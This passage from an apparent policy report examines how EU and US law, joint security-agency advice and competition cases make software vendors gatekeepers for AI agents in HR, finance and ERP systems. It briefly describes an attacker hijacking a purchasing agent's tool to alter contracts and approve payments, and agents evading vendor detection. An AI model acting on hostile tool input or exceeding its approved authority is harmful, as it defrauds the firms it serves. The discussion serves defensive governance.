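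The AI Act's high-risk rules therefore cover an agent that ranks ten applicants for a summer job but not one that sends €400,000 to a criminal's account. That is defensible for a law about people's rights, because a company can usually protect its own money more easily than a rejected applicant can challenge an employer. But it means the AI Act won't make any vendor require a second approval for changed bank details. For listed companies in the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act comes closer to requiring one.

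Two lighter duties apply to ordinary agents. One, in force since 2 August 2026, requires vendors to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are using AI, unless it is obvious. For example, a supplier who asks about a late payment should know if an agent answered. This safeguard comes with the product, so customers don't need to find a setting.

The other duty, which applies to both vendors and customers, is to take measures to improve the understanding of AI among staff who work with it. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, lawmakers softened this duty in July and now expect no specific level of knowledge. A company may well comply by showing its accounts clerks a short video.

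### An HR agent that starts ranking applicants

Suppose a vendor adds a general agent to its HR suite to answer questions about leave, draft letters and look up records. A recruiter with 300 applications for one job asks it to pick the best 20. The result looks good, and soon the department does this for every vacancy.

The agent's new task is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example, and the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a very similar tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a "top 5". The task is still high-risk even though the recruiter reads the twenty applications and can overrule the agent, because the Commission treats human review as a legal requirement for high-risk systems rather than an exemption.

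The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, as long as the system doesn't profile people. Converting CVs to one file format or sorting degrees into standard categories could qualify, but scoring applicants does not. Splitting the work among several agents on a platform doesn't avoid the rules, because the Commission would judge the agents together when their combined purpose is to select people. This would apply if one agent extracted each applicant's skills, another compared them with the job and a third booked the interviews.

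It is harder to say who the provider is. The answer depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the vendor sets through its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. The draft guidelines lead to these results:

| How the vendor presents the general agent | Provider of the applicant-ranking system |
|---|---|
| As a tool for ranking applicants, among other things | Vendor |
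| As useful for HR work of all kinds, with no limits | Vendor |
| Its terms forbid ranking applicants, but its sales demonstration shows it | Vendor |
| All its material clearly and consistently rules out ranking applicants | Customer |

A vendor that markets an agent for any purpose is therefore responsible for its high-risk uses too, especially those that are easy to foresee, such as ranking applicants in an HR suite. The European Commission adds that banning a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote it.

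If the vendor has properly ruled out the use, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a customer that changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The customer must then manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, check its data for bias, write the technical documentation, declare that the system meets the law and register it in an EU database. A bank with its own AI specialists might be able to do this, but a chain of six garden centres could not, and it would also lack most of the information it needed.

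According to Steptoe, the amended Act normally requires the original vendor to help the new provider by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. The vendor doesn't have to do this if it expressly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway has all of the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the vendor's help.

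The exception is fair to a vendor that never wanted its product used for hiring, and the vendor's ban effectively serves as notice to the customer to stop. But this works only if the customer knows about the ban. The recruiter has probably never seen the terms of service, and if the agent was turned on by default, the company's lawyers may not have read them recently either. The exception also gives vendors a good reason to forbid high-risk uses in writing while leaving the agent capable of them.

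A technical limit would protect applicants much more reliably. The vendor knows which records in its suite are job applications, so it could block the general agent from scoring them by default and offer a separate recruitment agent that meets the high-risk rules. The draft guidelines ask vendors to describe any limits clearly and consistently across all their material, but they don't ask for a technical block, so in this example the law mostly improves the vendor's documentation.

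It is also uncertain whether a recruiter's request changes a system's intended purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists creating an agent to sift CVs alongside the ways an organisation can become a provider. This is fairly clear when an employee builds the agent with a tool such as Copilot Studio, but much less clear when someone types a question to an existing agent. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, in which it will need to clarify whether habitually making such requests can turn a customer into a provider.

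The guidelines on high-risk systems are also unfinished. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But national authorities will probably follow the final version closely, so a vendor would be unwise to build a product on a reading of the Act that contradicts the guidelines.

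### Why the high-risk rules have to wait

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include the HR agent. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

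Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because several countries were late in setting up enforcement authorities and the technical standards weren't ready. The standards would tell vendors in detail how to build and test features such as human oversight. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

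No AI system legally counts as high-risk until the rules start, according to a Council of the EU paper on the proposed delay. The HR department in the example can therefore rank applicants today without being subject to the duties in Articles 14, 25 or 26. It must still follow data protection law, which restricts decisions that seriously affect people when software makes them alone. If the agent rejects 280 applicants without human review, the employer may already be breaking that law.

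The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules took effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. An agent in a cloud suite may run on a different model every few months, so its exemption could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption would soon end. If not, the agent could change almost completely and remain exempt.

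Nannini and colleagues discuss a related problem, where an agent's behaviour drifts after release because of what it stores or which tools it finds. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. Their paper addresses providers, but the point also matters to customers, who can't properly oversee a hiring agent if the vendor can't explain why it ranks people differently in June than it did in March.

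Responsibility for enforcement is also divided, and the EU has not put any single authority in charge of overseeing enterprise platforms. Under the July amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would supervise an agent that Google builds on its own model, while a national authority would supervise an SAP agent running on an OpenAI model. A vendor that changes model suppliers might also come under a different regulator.

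### The Cyber Resilience Act and default settings

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, is the EU law that deals most directly with defaults. It covers the security of software and connected devices, and it requires manufacturers to supply their products with a secure default configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a product tailored to that customer's needs. Automatic security updates, where suitable, must be on by default and easy to switch off.

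Under the new rule, a manufacturer of software like SAP's would have to sell it with risky connections already restricted, and a customer that needed them open would have to choose to open them. This requirement is very close to what the record of security settings supports.

The rule on defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively using, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours, and tell affected users. These duties would help customers after an attack, but they would not cover a case like CVE-2025-12420, the ServiceNow flaw that let outsiders impersonate employees, because nobody has shown that anyone abused it.

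The Act's main weakness here is that it covers products. An online service counts only if the manufacturer is responsible for it and a product can't perform one of its functions without it. An ERP system that a company installs on its own servers is clearly a product, but one that staff use entirely through a browser generally isn't. Microsoft and the authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the Act covers Copilot in the desktop version of Excel. Nannini and colleagues list the Act among the laws that may affect a coding agent whose code ends up in products, but don't list it for agents in HR or finance.

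As vendors move their customers to the cloud, more of the software will fall outside the rule on defaults. Another EU law, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage their security risks, but it mostly covers how they protect their own systems, not which settings their customers receive.

Even where the Cyber Resilience Act applies, it concerns security. It should prevent defaults like the Power Apps one that left lists of personal data open to anyone. It is unlikely to settle whether an agent with valid permissions may pay a €5,000 invoice without asking for approval, because no intruder is involved.

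### Vendors that supply banks

Banks and insurers in the EU have stricter rules under DORA. They remain responsible for the risks from their technology suppliers and have to keep a register of their contracts with them. DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly, which is unusual because financial regulators have traditionally supervised the bank and left it to manage its suppliers.

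On 18 November 2025, the supervisors named the first 19 critical ICT providers. They used the banks' registers to choose them, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. PwC Legal lists Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, Google Cloud and IBM among the 19. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday were not named, judging by that list and The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA*. The supervisors review the designations periodically, so any of the three could be added.

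According to PwC Legal, supervisors can inspect a designated company, issue recommendations, demand a plan to fix problems and, if necessary, take coercive measures. These powers don't set a default for AI agents, but a supervisor that found banks' agents running without proper logs could recommend that SAP turn the logs on. SAP might find it simpler to do so for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for banks, in which case customers other than banks would benefit too.

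That is still only a possibility. DORA aims to keep financial services running and secure, so supervisors have more reason to ask what happens when an agent fails or an intruder takes it over than whether it books repairs correctly. They also chose the 19 companies for their importance to finance as a whole, not for the risks of their agents. A bank that uses Workday for staff records has to manage that risk itself, and EU supervisors don't examine Workday as they do those 19 companies.

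### What six security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (CISA and the National Security Agency) published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The advice covers all agents based on language models and describes a safe agent more specifically than any of the laws do.

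It asks companies that develop and sell agents to build in "fail-safe defaults" and ways to contain unexpected behaviour. It also asks them to log agents' actions by default, let customers return to an earlier working version, and prevent agents from changing their own permissions. Before release, they should test agents in closed environments and have people try to break them.

The sections on deploying and running agents address vendors and operators together. An agent should stop and ask a person when it is unsure and never take a high-impact action without approval. People must decide in advance which actions need approval rather than leave that decision to the agent. The agencies also want agents to start with little access and gain more only as they prove reliable, and want logs stored where the agent can't alter them.

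One of their examples is close to the invoice case. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's identity. The agencies recommend giving the agent as little access as possible and checking its authority each time it does something important.

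The agencies' most demanding advice for customers is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A company that follows this probably can't let an agent run its payments or rank its applicants. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary at all before giving it to an agent. This is sensible and probably cheaper than any product in this field, but vendors are unlikely to promote it.

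The agencies' advice consists of non-binding recommendations with no penalties for ignoring them, and its disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. Many of the recommendations address vendors and operators together, so each can assume that the other will act. For example, if an agent ought to stop when it is unsure, the vendor has to build that behaviour and somebody has to make it the default, but the agencies don't specify who. A large customer could settle this by writing the recommendations into its next contract, but small customers usually have to accept the vendor's terms.

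### The United States

The main US proposals concern companies that develop the most advanced models. On 4 December 2026, the news site Transformer described three major bills, none of them law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. From that description, the bills would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to a company that only builds an HR agent on somebody else's model. They might apply to Microsoft and Google as model developers, but not because those companies run business software.

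The SAFE AI Act could still matter when an agent makes a mistake, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent sent a supplier's payment to a criminal, the supplier might have a claim against the model's developer even without a contract between them, although the developer is badly placed to prevent such a mistake.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Google is the only one that also sells a major office suite. Microsoft, SAP, Oracle, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday are not among the six. Audits may make the underlying models safer, but they don't change settings in any customer's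 tenant or require customers to do anything.

Existing discrimination law may affect vendors sooner. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent, in the legal sense, of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

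If that theory succeeds, a US vendor could be liable under existing law for hiring decisions made with its product. But the theory depends on employers having delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software. It would be harder to apply to a general agent whose vendor had prohibited using it to rank applicants, so a US employer that ranked applicants with it anyway might be the only party liable for the results.

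## Are software vendors fit to be gatekeepers?

Current law gives vendors few direct duties to make their customers' agents safe. Lawmakers could enlist vendors as gatekeepers, private parties that can prevent others' harmful conduct by withholding their service or approval. Banks already play this role under anti-money-laundering rules, which require them to check who their customers are and to act against suspicious payments. Under a similar rule, a software vendor might have to block the use of a supplier's new bank details until a second person confirmed them, even if the customer had never looked for that setting.

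### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but could have stopped. The examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman thought that enlisting such people was likely to work only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties that the state can realistically impose don't deter it.
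2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties don't deter enough payment fraud, and longer prison sentences would change little because the people who send false bank details are often abroad and hard to identify. An agent's honest mistake fits the theory less well because there is no wrongdoer to deter. The nearest equivalent is a customer that runs its agents carelessly, but it already loses its own money when it pays the wrong invoice. The case for a gatekeeper is stronger when somebody else suffers, such as a rejected job applicant or a patient whose records leak.

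Vendors' own incentives are also too weak to make them adopt many safeguards. Snowflake made multi-factor authentication a default only after the 2024 thefts, and Microsoft did so only after five years of low uptake. No law specifically required either company to act, so bad publicity and low uptake can prompt some changes. But they are unlikely to prompt vendors to do much about bookkeeping errors that hardly anyone outside the company hears about.

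A vendor can enforce rules on an agent much more reliably inside its own platform than outside it. If the ERP system rejects any payment that lacks a second approval, an email that tricks the agent can't get the payment through. A customer who dislikes the rule could move to another platform, but moving is so expensive that few would do it over one approval step.

The cost depends on what the vendor has to check. Once the code is written, checking that two different people approved a change costs almost nothing, but deciding whether an invoice for roof repairs is genuine takes someone who knows the building. Vendors therefore come close to meeting Kraakman's conditions when they enforce fixed rules about records, but fall well short when a check requires judgement about a customer's business.

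### The proposal to work through cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar role for compute providers, the firms that run the data centres where developers train and operate their models. The paper proposed regulating the most advanced AI through these firms. They would protect the models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify who the customers are and what kind of work they run, and cut off those that break the rules.

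The plan is practical partly because it covers only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, which few companies can afford. Compute providers also need little private information. They can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the training uses.

Heim and colleagues left ready-made software services out of their definition of compute providers, but noted that the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too. Each role has an equivalent on an enterprise platform. The vendor can protect agents' identities, log what agents do, verify that the right person approved an action, and block any action without that approval.

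An enterprise vendor may have hundreds of thousands of customers, nearly all of them harmless, so it would have to automate its checks. It can see far more than a compute provider. Heim and colleagues write that a compute provider can't currently verify details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. An ERP vendor's software already handles bank account details and the name of the person who changed them. This allows much more precise rules, but requiring vendors to report what they found would also let regulators see information from companies' private accounts. A check that runs inside the customer's tenant and alerts only the customer avoids most of this problem.

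Some compute providers also develop AI or work closely with a company that does. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company shouldn't escape the rules by treating its use of the data centre as internal. The same should apply to enterprise vendors, since Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce all sell agents that run on their own platforms.

There is little practical experience to learn from. Heim and colleagues used a US executive order as their main case study, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

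### How many companies a rule could reach

Microsoft's reach is the easiest to document. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, reported from the company's January earnings call that Microsoft 365 had 450 million commercial subscribers, 15 million of whom had a paid Copilot seat. By July, Microsoft (2026) counted more than 30 million paid seats, or about 7% of subscribers, though many others use the free Copilot Chat. A rule covering only paid Copilot would miss most of the people a rule on sign-ins or shared files would reach.

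Microsoft's business software has more than 15 million commercial users in the UK, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Salvador (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that the CMA's October count of organisations was more than one million. In May the CMA had written of "hundreds of thousands", so it may have changed what it counts.

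Microsoft's GitHub may have an even stronger position among programmers. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that 88.1% of respondents to a 2025 survey of developers used it. The provider competes with Microsoft's AI products, but the figure comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey probably over-represents people who use such tools.

The number of registered agents is a less useful measure of reach. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reported nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365 two months after its launch. They belonged to "tens of thousands" of companies, which implies an average of between 400 and 2,000 agents each. Most of Microsoft's customers evidently had few or none. Still, no customer or regulator has a view of what agents do across companies comparable to Microsoft's. A later summary, AlphaSense's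 *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, reports that Microsoft's compliance software had audited more than 7.6 billion agent activities, five times as many as a quarter earlier.

Microsoft has also shown that it can stop agents from working unless they are registered. Its notice *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (1 May 2026) gave administrators until 15 June to move certain agents to a new registration system, after which any that had not been moved would stop working. The new system was not due to reach all customers until late May, so some may have had about three weeks to comply. A government would probably have needed years to set up a mandatory register of agents.

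But the rule applied only to agents already registered through the old system. It didn't affect agents that had never appeared in any register, which are the ones an administrator most needs to find. Agents made with Microsoft's own tools, Copilot Studio and Foundry, didn't have to move. According to the notice, the change didn't affect how agents behave or what data they can access. The episode is good evidence that a vendor can enforce a condition quickly, but not that this condition made any agent safer.

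### Agents the vendor can't see

An employee can export a spreadsheet from the ERP system and give it to an agent running on a laptop. The agent might then rank suppliers or job applicants without contacting the platform again. The vendor could have limited the export, but it has no role in what the agent does with the data afterward.

A company can also build its own agent and connect it to the platform through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The vendor can see the requests but not the instructions that led to them. It can require the agent to identify itself and can refuse particular requests. If the customer runs the ERP system on its own servers, the vendor may not even see the requests.

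Agents that operate a web browser are harder still to control. Such an agent opens the same pages and clicks the same buttons as an employee, usually under the employee's login, so the platform records the employee's name. A vendor could look for signs of automation, such as forms filled in faster than a person could type, but a developer can slow the agent down. Strict API rules may make this worse, because a company that can't get its preferred agent approved for the API may let it click through the screens instead.

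A rule attached to a record covers many agents that a rule about agents would miss. For example, a requirement for a second approval of new bank details applies whether a browser agent, an in-house agent or a clerk enters them. The requirement can still fail if both approvers let the same agent click for them. Such rules also don't cover work done entirely outside the vendor's software, such as ranking applicants from an exported list, where only the employer or the agent's maker can intervene.

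### A calculation with invented numbers

A safeguard controlled by the vendor protects customers who would never have turned it on themselves, but one fault can remove everyone's protection at once. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers. If a safeguard is optional and 20% switch it on, 8,000 remain exposed. If the vendor turns it on by default and 90% keep it, 1,000 remain exposed. A 2% chance each year that the safeguard fails for all 9,000 customers who rely on it would add an average of 180 exposed customers a year, for a total of 1,180.

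The average hides what a bad year looks like. In 98 years out of 100, 1,000 customers are exposed, and in the other two all 10,000 are exposed together. Changing the invented numbers shows how far this matters:

| Assumption changed | Exposed if optional | Average exposed if on by default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 1,180 |
| Only 50% keep the default | 8,000 | 5,100 |
| The default safeguard fails in 50% of years | 8,000 | 5,500 |
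| The default safeguard fails in 80% of years | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| 80% switch on the optional safeguard | 2,000 | 1,180 |
| 80% switch it on, and the default fails in 15% of years | 2,000 | 2,350 |

With 20% uptake, the default does worse only if it fails in more than about 78% of years, but with 80% uptake that threshold falls to just over 11%. So the case for a default is strongest where customers are least likely to turn the safeguard on themselves, and it could disappear among large banks that would have done so anyway.

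The table also understates the risk of the optional safeguard, because it assumes that this safeguard never fails. In practice the vendor usually writes the code for both the default and optional versions, so the optional one can fail too. The Copilot email fault, for example, defeated policies that customers had set up themselves. If the same fault disables either version for everyone who uses it, the default never leaves more customers exposed than the optional version, as long as more customers have the safeguard on when it is the default.

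Counting exposed customers leaves out the cost of the safeguard itself. If 1% of exposed customers lose €50,000 each per year and the safeguard would prevent all these losses, it is worth €500 a year to the average exposed customer. If a company changes ten suppliers' bank details a month and each second approval takes ten minutes, it spends 20 hours a year on these approvals. At €25 an hour, they cost €500, which cancels the benefit. A company with more changes to approve would lose money on the safeguard unless it also had more to lose from fraud, which it often would.

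### Vendors earn more when customers use more

A vendor has a financial reason to be a lenient gatekeeper. Microsoft reported in one quarter that revenue from its commercial Microsoft 365 cloud services grew 19% while the number of seats grew 6%. It attributed the growth in revenue per user to Copilot and to E5, its more expensive subscription. Microsoft has also begun billing some agent features by use, so an approval step that stops a task can directly cost it money.

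Banks have the same conflict, since they earn fees from customers they may have to turn away. Regulators deal with it by threatening large fines for banks that ignore their duties. In Kraakman's theory, a gatekeeper's weak incentives are a reason to impose a duty, provided the law can make that duty effective. A regulator could check a vendor's default settings fairly easily by opening an ordinary account and seeing which safeguards are on.

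Oversight of vendors would also have to cover how their controls work. A vendor could meet the wording of a rule on approvals by offering a large "approve all" button, which would save the customer time but protect almost nobody. Rules for gatekeepers are easier to write for on/off settings than for screen design.

### Oversight as an extra

Vendors can also profit from the risk by charging for the tools to manage it. In 2023 a hacking group based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed in June because it had paid for more detailed logs. Customers with the standard service had no record of which messages someone had opened, so they had to buy an upgrade from Microsoft to spot a break-in that exploited Microsoft's failure to protect its key.

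That July, after discussions with CISA, Microsoft agreed to include more of these logs at no extra charge. It also doubled the standard period for keeping logs, from 90 to 180 days. The change shows that a vendor can move a safeguard into the basic price, but Microsoft did so only after an intrusion into the US government.

Microsoft still charges extra for many of the automatic limits in Agent 365. Storing and analysing billions of records is expensive, and if vendors had to include everything, they would probably raise the basic price, so companies without agents would subsidise those with many. That is a reasonable objection to giving away advanced threat searches, but a much weaker one to giving away a plain record of what an agent changed, since a customer needs that record to find out whether the vendor's product works.

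### When the safeguard itself causes the damage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Windows software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them one by one. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

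The CrowdStrike failure was worse than the one in the calculation, which left customers no worse off than if they had never had the safeguard. CrowdStrike's customers would have been better off that day with no protection. The equivalent on an ERP system would be a faulty check that rejected every payment on payday.

This objection is serious under the invented numbers. The default protects 7,000 more customers than the optional version, which at €500 each is worth €3.5 million a year. If the failure, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, were like CrowdStrike's, a loss of about €19,000 for each of the 9,000 customers would cancel that benefit. A medium-sized company that couldn't pay its staff or suppliers for two days could plausibly lose that much.

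Releasing changes in stages greatly reduces this danger. If the vendor tried each change on 5% of those customers first and caught the fault there, the fault would reach 450 customers instead of 9,000. The loss per customer would then have to be about €390,000 to cancel the benefit. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent this type of file to all its customers at once, including those that had chosen to stay a version behind. It later introduced staged releases for these files too and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

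When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, releasing the fix in stages leaves the last customers to receive it exposed for longest. A new rule about payment approvals is rarely that urgent, so a vendor could introduce it over a few weeks.

CrowdStrike's customers had also chosen its product, which wasn't a default in Windows. The danger comes from many companies relying on one supplier's code, and it applies to agents as much as to their safeguards. A vendor that replaces the model behind its invoice agent for every customer overnight takes a similar risk.

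### Rules that need no local knowledge

HFS Research's *Decide who owns the AI control plane* argues that no vendor should define accountability or human override on its own terms, because those are decisions for the company that uses the software. HFS sells advice to such companies, but it is right that vendors would make many of these decisions badly, because they don't know each customer's work.

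A gatekeeper doesn't have to make its customers' decisions for them. Airlines, one of Heim and colleagues' examples, verify passengers' identities without judging whether their journeys are a good idea. A vendor can likewise require a second person to confirm a new bank account and let the customer choose that person. If a rule needs a number, such as a refund limit, the vendor can set a default, but it would be a poor gatekeeper if it stopped customers from changing it.

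### Safety as a reason to keep rivals out

A vendor allowed to block unsafe agents may be tempted to judge its competitors' agents unsafe. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators already use large firms to inspect and punish the companies those firms do business with. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed version creates "unaccountable authority".

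SAP's API policy, published on 27 April 2026, is the clearest example so far. According to *SAP API Policy 2026*, a commentary that reproduces the main clause, SAP prohibits customers from connecting AI systems that plan or carry out a series of API calls, except by routes SAP has endorsed. The same clause restricts copying data out on a large scale.

SAP (2026) gives two main reasons. It reports that automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity, creating sudden loads that its interfaces weren't built to handle. It also warns of "shadow agents" that get past a company's usual security. Both problems are real, and SAP's gateway for outside agents includes some sensible safeguards. A developer registers an agent and receives credentials that work only for particular tools, and the customer can trace what the agent did.

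It is less clear how open the endorsed routes are. SAP says customers may use any outside AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture using open protocols, and don't have to use Joule, SAP's own assistant. But according to Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't*, SAP's chief customer officer concluded in an interview that agents would have to go through Joule. A customer planning a large project should ask SAP to state in writing whether Joule is required.

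SAP has enforced the policy more gently than its wording suggests. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* warned that enforcement would begin on 9 June, with a steep change in pricing in 2027. For 9 June, SAP planned a patch to close one interface, which some customers used to export data to other companies' products. Affected customers could suspend it until the end of December. SAP also promised to discuss problems with customers before restricting them, and not to use automatic blocks. This makes the policy less disruptive but leaves more to SAP's discretion, which is odd for a safety rule.

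Customers and competitors have objected to SAP's API policy. DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP users, thinks the rules could make it harder for companies to plan and innovate, according to E3 Magazine's *SAP API Policy* (2026). CISPE's *ECCO should scrutinise SAP* argues that security is no blanket excuse for denying access and that SAP could use the policy to steer customers to its own AI. CISPE is a trade association of cloud companies, some of which would like to host that AI themselves. SAP staff told ASUG, the American user group, that the policy was "not about shutting doors", according to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026).

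SAP has to slow down requests when millions arrive at once, its chief executive, Christian Klein, said, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. That justifies a limit on traffic, which can apply equally to Joule, a rival's agent and an old reporting program without SAP having to decide whose agents may connect.

Salesforce restricts outside apps but leaves the decision about which to allow to the customer, whose administrator can install an app from any company. Techzine compares Salesforce and ServiceNow favourably with SAP, and for Salesforce's main platform that seems fair. But Salesforce also owns the messaging service Slack, which changed its API terms in May 2025 so that outside companies could no longer copy or store its messages in bulk, even when the customer wanted them to. Slack presented the change as a protection for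 customers' data, but it also hindered companies whose AI search tools compete with Salesforce's own.

### What competition authorities have decided

Competition authorities and courts have examined both Microsoft and SAP, though mostly over other conduct:

| Case | Latest step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| UK competition authority, Microsoft | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 | Bundling, compatibility and choice of AI tools |
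| European Commission, SAP | Binding commitments from 10 July 2026 | Support for ERP software on customers' own servers |
| German competition authority, SAP | Preliminary inquiry closed on 30 July 2026 | Rivals' access to customers' data |
| Celonis against SAP, US federal court | Judge let antitrust claims proceed in October 2025 | Access to data for a rival analysis product |

The British case is the most relevant to agents. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose specific requirements on the company's business software. The status wouldn't mean that Microsoft had broken the law. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA wants to find out whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other providers can compete fairly with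 Copilot. Microsoft replied that Copilot and its other products work alongside competing services, Salvador reports. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) was still a proposal on 2 December, when the CMA published responses to its consultation.

The CMA is concerned about barriers that make it hard for customers to leave Microsoft. In Kraakman's terms, these barriers make Microsoft a more effective gatekeeper, because customers can't easily avoid a safeguard by switching vendors. If the CMA makes switching easier, customers could more easily avoid a safeguard that only Microsoft imposed. That is a good reason to apply any legal duty to all the vendors in a market, rather than to keep customers locked in.

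SAP's cases have mostly ended without a finding against it. The European Commission announced changes that let customers choose other companies to support their ERP software (*Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns*). SAP is applying the changes worldwide for ten years, but they don't cover agents (SAP, 2026).

*SAP sees German watchdog drop probe into data-access terms* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Cartel Office found no evidence that SAP was unlawfully restricting rivals' access to customers' data, and that it will keep monitoring the market. SAP's *Statement on the Decision of the German Federal Cartel Office* adds that the API policy doesn't restrict customers' options for extracting their data. Even if that is right, a company could easily be able to extract its data from SAP but not to let a rival's agent create orders or approve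 invoices there.

Celonis, which makes software for analysing how companies' processes run, alleges in a US lawsuit that SAP blocked access to data to favour its own competing product, Signavio. Bloomberg Law's *SAP Must Face Celonis Antitrust Claims Over Software in US Court* (2025) reported that a federal judge let revised claims go ahead after dismissing an earlier version. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

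None of these decisions settles when a vendor may exclude another company's agent on safety grounds. An authority that had to decide could start by checking whether the vendor applies the same rules to its own agents. If SAP's Joule had to register, use narrow credentials and wait for a second approval on the same terms as a rival's agent, SAP would have a strong argument that the rules were about safety. If only outside agents had to, SAP would need to show that they were more dangerous, most obviously by publishing the test results for both.
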